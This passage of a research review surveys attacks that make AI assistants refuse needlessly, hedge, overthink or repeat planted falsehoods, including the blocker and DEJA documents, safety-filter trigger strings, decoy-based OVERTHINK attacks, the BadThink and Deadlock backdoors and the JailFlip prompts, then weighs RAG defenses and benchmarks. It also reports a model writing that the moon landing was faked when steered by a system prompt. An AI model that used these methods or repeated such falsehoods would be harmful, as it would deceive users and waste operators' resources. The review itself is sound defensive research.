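Planting an instruction is the simplest method, but it works only on models that follow instructions in fetched text, and developers train models not to. The automatic search produces text that contains no instruction, and it needs no knowledge of the model. However, it tried 32 replacements at each step and took about 160 steps on average, so an attacker would have to edit the document and query the system about 5,000 times. The resulting text is gibberish, which a filter for improbable text detects well. Rewording the user's question also cut the search's success rate to between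 2% and 16%.

Blockers made for one model seldom worked on another. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked at most 13% of questions. When the researchers ran the search directly against three commercial models, the resulting blockers worked on three of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini, three for Gemini 1.5 Flash and one for GPT-4o. These models are now old, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

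Shafran and colleagues also argue that existing measures of trustworthiness miss this weakness. Llama-2-7B scored highest of three small models on DecodingTrust, a widely used trustworthiness benchmark, yet it was the easiest to block. One reason may be that such benchmarks give higher scores to models that avoid offensive text, and models that avoid it more readily are easier to push into refusing. The researchers also report that higher safety scores go with greater vulnerability, but three models are too few to establish that, and other safety benchmarks showed no clear relationship. Their narrower claim that existing measures miss the weakness still holds, because a benchmark can't measure resistance to needless refusals if it never tries to provoke them.

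### Answers that commit to nothing

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DEJA that makes a system give fluent but useless answers, which are harder for an operator to count than open refusals. For example, an attacked system asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California" might discuss the song at length and conclude that accounts of its origin conflict.

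The DEJA attack plants a document that starts with the question, gives relevant background and then invents disagreements or uncertainty. A language model scores each answer the system gives for how well it resolves the question and how many specific facts it contains. The attack keeps rewriting the document until the score is low, but not so low that the answer is an outright refusal. More than 79% of the time, the system gave an answer with little useful content, and it openly refused less than 15% of the time.

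Developers rightly train models to hedge when the evidence is uncertain, and DEJA exploits this with a document that introduces uncertainty. The document is ordinary prose, so it gets past the filter that catches gibberish blockers. Most of the tests used old open models such as Llama 2, although the documents also worked on some commercial models.

### Setting off the safety filter

Many services run each request through a safety filter, often a separate model that labels it safe or unsafe. Jailbreaks get harmful requests past the filter, but an attacker can also make it block harmless ones. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) demonstrates such an attack. The attacker hides a short string in the template that a user's software adds to every prompt, which causes the filter to reject harmless questions about programming or mathematics.

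The search for this string starts with an openly harmful request, which the filter already flags. It then deletes and replaces tokens, favoring versions that are shorter and less recognizably harmful but still set off the filter. Strings of about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of harmless requests on Llama Guard 3, a filter that anyone can download. Strings found without access to the filter's internals still blocked about 85%. On GPT-4o, which refuses requests itself, the attack blocked at most 16%.

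Newer versions of the filter were easier to trigger. With the string at a random place in the prompt, the attack caused the first Llama Guard to block 54% of requests, the second 80% and the third 84%. A good filter must detect dangerous requests even when they are disguised or surrounded by innocent text, but one that does this more aggressively may also block innocent text because of a single disguised fragment. That would explain the trend, though the versions also differ in other ways, and the study didn't test the effect of strictness alone.

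Two defenses that made the filter less sensitive reduced the number of blocked requests, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests. The attack is hard to deliver because it requires control of the user's template. Someone with that control could add false claims instead, as in Xmera. A user whose every request fails also has an obvious reason to inspect the software.

An attacker who can supply fine-tuning data can also make a model refuse harmless prompts that contain a trigger sentence. Twenty poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of such prompts, but GPT-4o refused only 12.5%.

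### When is refusal the right response?

If the only evidence that a medicine is safe in pregnancy is an anonymous web page, an assistant should decline to rely on it. A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, unlike one who gets a confident false answer.

An attacker can make an assistant refuse by planting suspicious evidence. For example, if an assistant refuses whenever its sources conflict, a company can keep a product recall out of the assistant's answers by publishing one page that denies the recall. The page doesn't have to convince anyone, because the conflict alone triggers the refusal.

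A better rule is for the assistant to set the suspicious page aside, answer from the remaining sources, and refuse only if too little good evidence is left. However, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CamoDocs* that TrustRAG, a defense that groups fetched documents and discards suspicious ones, reduced poisoning but made the system substantially less useful on questions that depend on retrieval. An attacker who imitates genuine documents might get the defense to discard the genuine ones too.

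When sources disagree, the assistant can often report the disagreement and name them. For example, it can say "The safety regulator announced a recall, and an unsigned page disputes it," which still gives the user the important fact. This works only if the assistant knows which source to trust more. Refusing to choose is reasonable when reliable sources conflict about something dangerous, but an easily fabricated page shouldn't be enough to make the assistant refuse.

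### Decoy problems and the bill

An attacker can also raise the cost of an answer without blocking it. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in text that a reasoning model fetches, to make the model do extra reasoning. The decoys are meant to leave the answer correct, unlike distractors that change it, so that nobody notices the attack. Providers often hide the reasoning trace, so the user sees an ordinary reply.

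An easier problem can make a better decoy than a harder one. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a model can check each small step of a Sudoku and go back when it finds a mistake. Their main decoy was a planning problem that takes many such steps. The planted text gives the model a reason to solve the problem by asking it to use the solution to make a barely noticeable change to its answer to the user.

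The study's headline figures are increases of 13, 46 and 12 times on three datasets. They are the largest increases among nine models:

| Dataset | Model | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, factual questions | o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| MuSR, reasoning about stories | o4-mini | 290 | 3,530 | 12× |

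The multiplier reaches 46 on SQuAD because those questions normally need very little reasoning. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every kind of question, so the decoy added roughly the same amount of work each time.

Accuracy mostly stayed the same, but Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries, and Grok's fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD.

The attack made GPT-5's reasoning on SQuAD grow 20-fold, from about 150 to 2,940 tokens per question. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the reasoning for 1,000 questions would cost $1.50 normally and $29.40 under attack, so the attacker's page would have to reach 1,000 questions to cost the operator an extra $28. At the $270 per million that they give for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same reasoning would cost about $40 normally and $794 under attack. Users with a flat subscription wouldn't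 pay this directly, but they would wait longer and might use up their allowance.

### Newer models and coding agents

An updated version of the study includes Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The researchers conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. GPT-5 used more tokens under attack than the older o3-mini on FreshQA (3,610 compared with 2,180) but fewer on SQuAD (2,940 compared with 4,900).

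The researchers also tested coding agents, which write and run software, by planting decoys in files the agents read. The decoys were most effective in skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Other output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2,495 → 10,545 |
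| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 182 → 389 |

All the finished programs passed their tests. For Codex and Claude Code, most of the waste was outside the reasoning, because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy. The study focuses on reasoning tokens, so it understates the waste for these two agents, though a developer could notice the extra files.

Three filters designed to catch unsafe prompts or prompt injection missed the decoys, which contain nothing harmful. Asking another model to remove irrelevant text worked better, but it cut accuracy by about half when the attacker had mixed the decoy with information needed for the answer. An operator could instead set a reasoning limit based only on the user's question, before the model reads any text from third parties.

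An attacker with a copy of the model can search for text that makes it reason longer, without using a decoy. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for ten tokens to add to the end of a mathematics problem. On one small model, average reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens, and the time per answer rose from 22 to 55 seconds. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 92% on 50 problems, so not all of the extra effort was wasted.

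### Backdoors that prolong reasoning

An attacker can also build the delay into a model. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on examples in which an oddly formal request to be careful preceded heavily padded reasoning and a correct answer. The request then acted as a trigger, making a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning 17 times longer on a set of competition mathematics problems without reducing its accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew by a similar factor, but its accuracy fell by 37%, which made the attack easier to notice.

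The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 poisoned documents in pre-training, whereas poisoned examples made up at least 10% of BadThink's fine-tuning data. Poisoning that large a share is feasible for a company that supplies the whole dataset, but much less so for an outsider.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Deadlock attack, which keeps a model reasoning so that it never gives an answer. The attacker changes only the list of numbers that represents one rare token, tuning them so that whenever the model finishes a sentence, it will probably continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But". With the token in the prompt, four open models kept reasoning until they reached the 4,000-token limit in every test, even when instructed to be brief.

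The researchers couldn't get the same effect from ordinary text, so the attacker has to persuade someone to deploy the altered model. The attacker can then tie up the victim's servers by sending prompts that contain the token. A token limit caps the computation each prompt uses, but a user who triggers the loop still gets no answer.

### Delays in robots

A moving robot may not be able to wait for a slow answer the way a chatbot user can. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) attacked models that choose a robot's next action from a camera image. Their attacker puts up a readable sign that combines an imaginary dilemma with demands for detailed reasoning. The model's reasoning then goes back and forth between what the sign describes and what the camera shows.

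Across 3,000 road images, four such signs slowed three models by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. In an indoor test with a printed sign about two meters from a camera on a small robotic vehicle, one model took 4.74 times as long to respond, and the other two took about twice as long.

In one road example, a model took 8 seconds to respond with random text on the sign and 48 seconds with the attack. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 110 meters in the first case and 660 in the second. Even the shorter delay is too long for emergency braking, so a sensible designer wouldn't use such a model for it. Slower decisions, such as choosing a route around an obstacle, are a more realistic target. The study measured response times, not accidents, so the physical danger is inferred.

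Han and colleagues recommend a strict time limit, after which the robot switches to a smaller model or a safe default action. This limits the delay, but an attacker can then try to trigger the switch deliberately. If the default is to stop, anyone with a printer may be able to stop the robot, although stopping will often be safer than acting on a decision that comes too late.

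## Which defenses keep answers correct, and at what cost?

A defense can stop an assistant from repeating planted falsehoods by making it refuse questions, but an assistant that refuses too often isn't useful. A fair test therefore measures accuracy both with and without an attack, and the extra time each answer takes. Most of the research concerns RAG systems, where a defender can act before documents enter the collection, after the search but before the model reads the results, in the model itself, or after the model answers.

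### Choosing sources

Defenses can first stop a planted document when it enters the collection, but researchers have mostly neglected this stage. Of the four defense papers in Xu and colleagues' survey that focus on the collection, two trace bad answers back to stored documents afterwards. The other two work with provenance records, which show where a document came from. One of them, Proof-Carrying Answers, uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence.

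A provenance record can establish where a document came from but not whether it is true. For example, a company can validly sign a false claim about its own product. Records are most useful where few people can add documents, as in a hospital's collection of guidelines, because the system can reject any document without an approved author. On the open web, a record might only confirm that an anonymous account posted a comment.

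Operators can also screen new documents automatically, but *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that such screening can't stop coordinated poisoning without rejecting too many good documents. Screening happens before anyone asks a question, so a document that will dominate the results for one question may look ordinary when it arrives. Broader rules, such as exclusion lists or a ban on user-written pages, are simpler to apply but miss copies of the same claims on other sites.

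### Detecting instructions and detecting falsehoods

Many filters for fetched text look for prompt injection. They can often recognize it from the text alone, because an order to the assistant doesn't belong in a product review or a medical leaflet. But the text alone doesn't show whether a statement is false. "The clinic closes at five" and "The clinic closes at six" are equally normal sentences, and an assistant that has to look up the clinic's hours doesn't know enough to tell which is false.

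This is why the language model that checked for attacks in the CorruptRAG experiments caught nearly all the planted instructions but few of the plain false claims. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) found a similar gap in the models that write the answers. They often ignored planted commands, but an attack that acknowledged the right answer and then falsely claimed it had been revised still succeeded 50% to 75% of the time against InstructRAG, a defense that asks the model to reason about which passages are useful before it answers. The invented revision gives the model a plausible reason to choose the false passage.

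### Filtering fetched passages

Because a filter usually can't check the facts, it looks for signs of how attackers work. TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, runs up to three checks on the 50 passages that a search returns:

1. It groups the passages by meaning, using a different embedding model from the search, and keeps the largest group.
2. It discards passages whose opening words closely match the question, since attackers often copy the question there.
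3. A language model answers the question from memory. TRIS then discards passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

By default, the third check runs only when the other two disagree. The second provides nearly all the protection against the standard PoisonedRAG attack. On Natural Questions, it cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 4% by itself, and adding the first check lowered the rate only to 3%. The two checks together take about 12 milliseconds.

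An attacker who knows about the second check can paraphrase the question instead of copying it. Bin Munir and colleagues tried this adaptive attack, and almost every planted passage still reached the top 50. With only the first two checks on, the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA. Turning on the third check reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers didn't test attackers who also know TRIS's embedding model or its thresholds.

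The third check also depends on what the model learned in training. It abstained on all ten questions about events after training, which is better than guessing but means it offers no protection on recent news.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) uses a second model, called a surrogate encoder, to compare the effects of the passages. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the system records how the encoder's internal numbers change. Subtracting the average change removes what the passages have in common, mainly their topic. The system then finds the geometric median of the remaining changes, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few unusual passages can't move this point far. The system discards passages that lie too far from the others and gives at most half of the original set to the model that answers the question.

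The table shows accuracy with and without PoisonedRAG. RAGSentinel's tests used Llama-3.1-8B with one planted passage among ten, while TRIS's used GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 fetched passages and five planted ones. Because the tests differ, the table doesn't show which defense is better.

| Defense and questions | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Attack, undefended | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
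| RAGSentinel, Natural Questions | 78% | 71% | 56% | 68% |
| RAGSentinel, HotpotQA | 76% | 61% | 43% | 60% |
| RAGSentinel, MS-MARCO | 86% | 72% | 60% | 71% |
| TRIS, Natural Questions | 76% | – | 33% | 74% |
| TRIS, HotpotQA | 74% | – | 13% | 58% |
| TRIS, MS-MARCO | 82% | – | 32% | 76% |

The main TRIS results don't include the defended system's accuracy without an attack. Bin Munir and colleagues report "clean accuracy" for this system, but they measured it while the attack was running. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much the filter reduces correct answers for ordinary users.

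RAGSentinel's figures do show this cost, and with Llama it is high. Suppose a defense loses c points of accuracy without an attack and gains g points under one. If attackers target a share p of all questions, the defense raises overall accuracy only when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + g).

On Natural Questions, c is 7 and g is 12, so RAGSentinel gains more right answers than it loses only if attackers target more than 37% of questions. The threshold is 47% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. With another model, Mistral-7B, it falls to about 17% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and to zero on MS-MARCO, where the filter lost no right answers. This calculation treats all errors as equal, but a hospital might accept several extra ordinary mistakes to avoid one answer that an attacker chose.

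RAGSentinel roughly doubles the time per question, from half a second to about one second. Quan and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks that selected planted passages to get past particular parts of the filter. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. The attackers knew the method but had no access to the surrogate encoder. These results may overstate how well the defense holds up, since the default encoder is a public model that an attacker could download and test against.

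A defense can also have a low attack success rate and still give users wrong answers, because the rate counts only the wrong answers that the attacker chose. Quan and colleagues compared RAGSentinel with TrustRAG, which also checks passages against the model's own knowledge. Under PoisonedRAG, RAGSentinel had the lower attack success rate in all nine combinations of model and question set, but TrustRAG gave more correct answers in seven of them.

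TrustRAG can also cause false answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an adapted version on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. They checked by hand the answers that appeared to change and found that the defense had prevented 16 endorsements of the attacker's claim but introduced 6 new ones, a net reduction of 10.

### Answering from each passage separately

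RAGSentinel still puts the surviving passages into one prompt, where a planted passage can discredit the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this with a method called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. The system then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one answer.

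Suppose a search returns ten passages. Seven lead to the right answer and three contain nothing useful, so the model abstains on those three. If an attacker replaces three of the seven useful passages, the right answer still wins by at least four votes to three. Replacing a fourth can make it lose by four votes to three. If the planted passages push out the three useless ones first, the attacker needs five to force a tie.

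This result holds whatever the planted passages contain. Even a passage stating that all older sources are outdated, as in CorruptRAG, gets only one vote, because the model never processes it together with those sources. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG can handle this by counting keywords, with each answer adding at most one to a keyword's count. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords alone. Another version adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate passages at every step, which also limits each passage's influence.

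Xiang and colleagues calculated how many questions RobustRAG would answer correctly no matter what an attacker put in one of ten passages. This guaranteed accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short written answers. Accuracy against actual attacks was much higher. On one set of short-answer questions, PoisonedRAG cut an undefended Mistral model's accuracy to 16%, while the keyword version of RobustRAG scored 72%, compared with its guaranteed 38%. A more effective attack might lower accuracy further than PoisonedRAG did, but not below the guaranteed level.

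RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in Xiang and colleagues' tests. It lowered accuracy only slightly on simple questions, but it has trouble when the answer depends on facts from several passages, because the model never receives those passages together. With no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 71–76% to 55–57% in Quan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, which has many such questions.

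### When the majority is false

The guarantee depends on useful genuine passages outnumbering planted ones. On an obscure question, perhaps only one of ten passages has the answer and the other nine give no answer. A single planted passage can then tie the vote, and two can win it. If the attacker replaces the only genuine source, no correct votes remain. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no way of combining the passages can solve this without outside knowledge.

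Copied pages cause a less obvious failure. If seven pages repeat the same wrong press release, the system counts seven votes from one source as strong agreement. An attacker can exploit this by publishing one claim on many sites, as the propaganda networks already do. The mathematics still holds, but m is the number of planted passages, and one person can write several.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested this weakness by planting three passages for each question in a system that reads five. At least one reached the model in 94% of cases, and all three did in 53%, giving the attacker a majority. When at least one arrived, the attack succeeded 58% of the time without a defense and 51% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG held the attack to 23% when one planted passage arrived, but to only 59% when all three did. It also lowered accuracy without an attack from 33% to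 22%.

Li and colleagues' own defense, CoordGuard, removes a group of passages that closely resemble both the question and each other, whereas the usual rule is to trust such a group. This cut attack success from 58% to 17%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 33% to 19%, because legitimate passages about the same event also resemble each other. A gentler setting, which removes only groups that are unusually similar, kept accuracy at nearly 32% but let 33% of attacks succeed. The full check takes about 33 milliseconds per question.

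A similar defense, *GuardRAG* (2026), also has trouble when honest passages agree, and its signal weakens when there are only a few planted passages. RAGSentinel is weak when there are many, and its attack success rate exceeded its accuracy with four or more planted passages among ten. The wording of three similar passages doesn't show whether they come from three honest sources or one attacker, so a system also needs information about who published them.

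### Source reputation

A search engine's ranking is one measure of a site's reputation, since it partly reflects the site's authority as well as its match to the question. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adds this ranking to the voting approach. It answers from each passage separately, uses another model to find contradictions between the answers, and keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

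Shen and colleagues tested the defense with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, using ten passages. With no attack, accuracy was 66% with the defense and almost the same without it. The defense raised accuracy from 31% to 60% when the top-ranked passage was attacked, and from 41% to 65% when the lowest-ranked one was. These attacks used planted instructions, but they report similar trends for planted falsehoods. In a version that read 50 passages, accuracy held up fairly well even when the attacker controlled 40% of them, though these were always the lowest-ranked ones.

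Researchers disagree about how far to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than two decades making high ranks hard to fake, while Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Field evidence partly supports both views. A new scam site may struggle to reach the top, but a scammer can benefit from an established site's rank by posting a phone number on a university's website or commenting on a popular Reddit thread. Reputation would be a better guide if it were judged for each passage's author instead of the whole site, but search rankings don't make that distinction.

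### Training and instructing the model

Developers can also train the model to handle misleading text. Xu and colleagues list methods that fine-tune models on misleading passages so that they learn to ignore them, and others that teach models to take a source's credibility into account. Training against distractors improved some models considerably, but those distractors were usually off the subject, whereas a planted fact is on the subject and may look identical to a real update. A model that learned to reject anything contradicting its training data would also reject a drug recall issued after its training.

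Telling the model to be careful requires far fewer resources, but it can backfire. Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence and tested it on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question. With the instruction, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, as judged by another model, rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. One possible reason is that the instruction didn't identify the false passage, so it may have led the model to discount accurate passages. The test used an older 8-billion-parameter model, and newer models may handle the instruction better.

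### Checking the answer and its citations

An operator can check an answer before the user sees it. One check measures the model's uncertainty, which catches some attacks but works least well when a planted statement makes the model confident. Another common check compares the answer with the passages it cites. This can catch hallucinations, which the cited passages don't support, but not retrieval poisoning, because the attacker wrote the planted passage to support the false claim.

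Checking against an independent database, as NYU Langone's medical filter does, is more useful. But few subjects have such a database, and those that exist will lack anything too recent or local, such as an airline's new support number.

Citations can also let users judge the evidence themselves. Someone who sees that advice about a medicine comes from an anonymous comment may decide not to follow it. This works only if the user notices the citation, opens it and recognizes that the source is unreliable. If, hypothetically, one user in ten opened the source and half of those recognized the problem, the citation would protect only 5% of users. The defense studies scored the systems' answers but didn't test how people read them, so they don't show how many users check citations or how many false answers they would catch by doing so.

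Opening the source may even make matters worse, because a user who follows a citation to a false phone number on a genuine university page will seem to find confirmation. Showing who wrote the passage and when, next to the claim, would help more than a bare link, because the user could see that the author is anonymous without opening anything.

### Tracing a bad answer

After a wrong answer gets through, RAGForensics uses a language model to look for the passages responsible. The operator can then delete them, which protects later users who ask the same question unless the search finds another copy. This works only if somebody notices the error, and users often don't.

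TRACE, introduced in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), looks for the attacker's answer before the system replies. It first measures how strongly each word in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin, "Yes, the answer is:", ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. In a balanced setting, a phrase becomes a suspect if it is among the most influential in at least four of the five fetched passages. TRACE then repeats the measurement with the suspect phrase as the expected answer. If the same influential words recur, it raises an alarm and names them.

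Because TRACE is a detector, it has no answer accuracy of its own. In the balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of passages chosen because several legitimate passages in each set supported the same answer. In a more sensitive setting, TRACE took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on a third. It needs access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model through an interface can't use it.

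Even a 13% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, 100,000 questions would include 100 attacks. TRACE would catch 88 of them and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be genuine. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as an early screen, with a slower check after each alarm.

The tests of TRACE covered only PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question, and did not include an adaptive attack. An attacker could plant a single passage, as CorruptRAG does, and leave no repeated phrase for TRACE to find. Wording the false answer differently in each passage might also evade TRACE.

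## Why does safety evaluation center on harmful compliance?

Most tests of poisoning defenses come from academic research on RAG. Someone who wants to know whether a model is safe is more likely to look at a general safety benchmark or a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The best-known benchmarks largely concentrate on harmful compliance, which means giving a user content or help that the model should refuse. System cards are often criticized for the same focus. Those published in 2026 cover much more, but they rarely test whether an attacker can make a model's answers false.

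### What the benchmarks measure

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviors, such as helping with a cyberattack, and tested how often 18 attack methods could get models to produce them. They started from the usage policies of four AI companies and chose acts that break laws or widely held norms. One of their seven categories is misinformation that the user asks for, such as an email persuading a particular voter that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes. HarmBench doesn't cover cases where a user asks an honest question and the model lies.

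*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories with 1,000 official test prompts each, all representing malicious or vulnerable users. One category is specialized advice on health, money, law and elections, where a false answer can do serious harm. But the grading rules require evaluators to ignore whether the advice is true. Advice passes if it includes a disclaimer and fails without one, so a wrong dose could pass and a correct one could fail. Only the defamation category depends on whether a statement is false, and it concerns harm to the person described rather than to the user.

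MLCommons has since drafted a jailbreak benchmark that keeps the same hazards and grading, and its scores still measure harmful content. None of the 39 systems it tested did better under attack than without one. A standard for the reliability of AI agents is in development, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

Tests labeled "security" can also focus on harmful compliance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

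### What the system cards measure

Two system cards from September 2026 are broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Both companies have since released newer versions.

| Evaluation | Harmful compliance | Prompt injection | Accuracy without an attacker | Accuracy under attack |
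|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 behaviors | No | No | No |
| AILuminate | 12 hazards, with and without jailbreaks | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra card | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Yes, mainly against agents | Health questions, chats that users flagged for errors | None in its accuracy tests |
| Claude 5.1 card | Harmful requests, malicious use of agents | Yes, mainly against agents | Health questions, factual questions on 41 topics | Partly, through a test of honesty under pressure |

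Both companies tested for prompt injection with versions of a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers plant text meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, though the two setups differed. These tests count only harmful actions, so an agent that merely repeated a planted lie to its user would pass.

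The accuracy tests have the opposite limitation, because nobody was trying to mislead the model in either one. OpenAI checked whether Astra made factual errors in conversations where users had caught earlier models making them. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 questions that it had to answer from memory.

MASK comes closest to testing accuracy under attack. In this test, a user or system prompt pushes a model to contradict its stated belief. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models. The model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked when the system prompt steered it to do so. In its reasoning trace, it recognized the claim as false but considered the request "low-harm". However, MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so a model that believed a forged document and repeated it would count as honest.

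Both companies therefore test accuracy and test attacks, but they seldom test the two together.

### Where the emphasis came from

The best-documented explanation is that company policies and laws prioritize catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Because Astra reached its "Critical" level for hacking, OpenAI had to add safeguards even for use inside the company. Anthropic has a similar policy for catastrophic risks, and a separate framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Mazeika and colleagues also note that their categories match the concerns of regulators and of high-profile lawsuits against AI companies.

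These priorities also show in what companies publicize. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety points about Astra's launch. None concerns factual accuracy, even though the full card reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor.

Refusal training is another likely cause. Developers train models to decline certain requests, which gives researchers a clear boundary to test with adversarial prompts. The grader has to recognize the forbidden behavior but doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as focusing primarily on the ability to refuse harmful requests under pressure. Mazeika and colleagues also used automated attacks to train a model to refuse more reliably, so work on attacks and defenses supported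 each other.

False answers fall under several other headings. Anthropic reports health questions under capabilities, memory questions under honesty and hallucinations, and planted instructions under agentic safety. Each choice makes sense on its own, but a planted falsehood is an attack that looks like a hallucination in the output, so a security team and an accuracy team can each regard it as the other's problem. Google's refusal to treat the fake support numbers as a security flaw suggests that this happens in practice.

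Disagreement about what is true explains less of the focus on harmful compliance. Ghosh and colleagues wanted graders to be consistent and the rules to work in every country, and people can agree more easily on whether an answer has a disclaimer than on whether it's true. This is a good reason to avoid disputed political claims, but it doesn't apply to facts nobody seriously disputes, such as an airline's phone number. People also disagree about what counts as harmful.

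Companies may also focus on harmful compliance because it embarrasses them, though they have little reason to admit this in a system card. Anyone can see the problem in a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon, while only people who know the right dose of a drug will notice that a chatbot gave the wrong one. But an absurd falsehood can be just as embarrassing, as when DuckDuckGo's AI summary reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

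### The case for widening the scope

Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreaks*, make the fullest argument for including false answers in safety evaluation. They map the risks by whether a question looks harmful and whether the answer is correct:

| | Harmful-looking question | Harmless-looking question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A criminal gets instructions that work | The user gets good service |
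| Incorrect answer | A criminal gets instructions that fail | The user may be hurt |

Correct answers are dangerous when the question is dangerous, but safe when it is harmless. A model that learns only to recognize dangerous questions has no protection against giving harmful wrong answers to harmless ones, because nothing about those questions looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this danger "implicit harm". Refusals don't fit naturally into this classification because they are neither correct nor incorrect.

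Their benchmark, JailFlipBench, consists of yes-or-no questions for which a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as whether butter helps a severe burn heal. They wrote 30 questions for each candidate topic and filtered them using a language model and human checks, leaving 413 seed questions on 22 topics. Each seed question has two versions, one where the harmful answer is yes and one where it is no. Each version comes in eight styles, including slang, typos, Chinese and German, for a total of 6,608 variants.

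Some of the questions look harmful, such as whether businesses can underreport cash sales without triggering an audit, or whether bleach would remove all identifying traces from fingerprints at a crime scene. An ordinary safety filter might reasonably stop both.

The attack on these questions is called JailFlip. The simpler version asks the model for a false but plausible answer. The strongest prompt gives the model the right answer, then tells it not to use that answer and to argue confidently for the opposite without a disclaimer. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the ten models tested.

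| Model | Neutral question | Request for a false answer | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.1% | 78.0% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.6% | 55.1% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.4% | 59.9% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 45.9% | 0.41% |
| Qwen-Plus | 92.1% | 19.5% | 0.02% |

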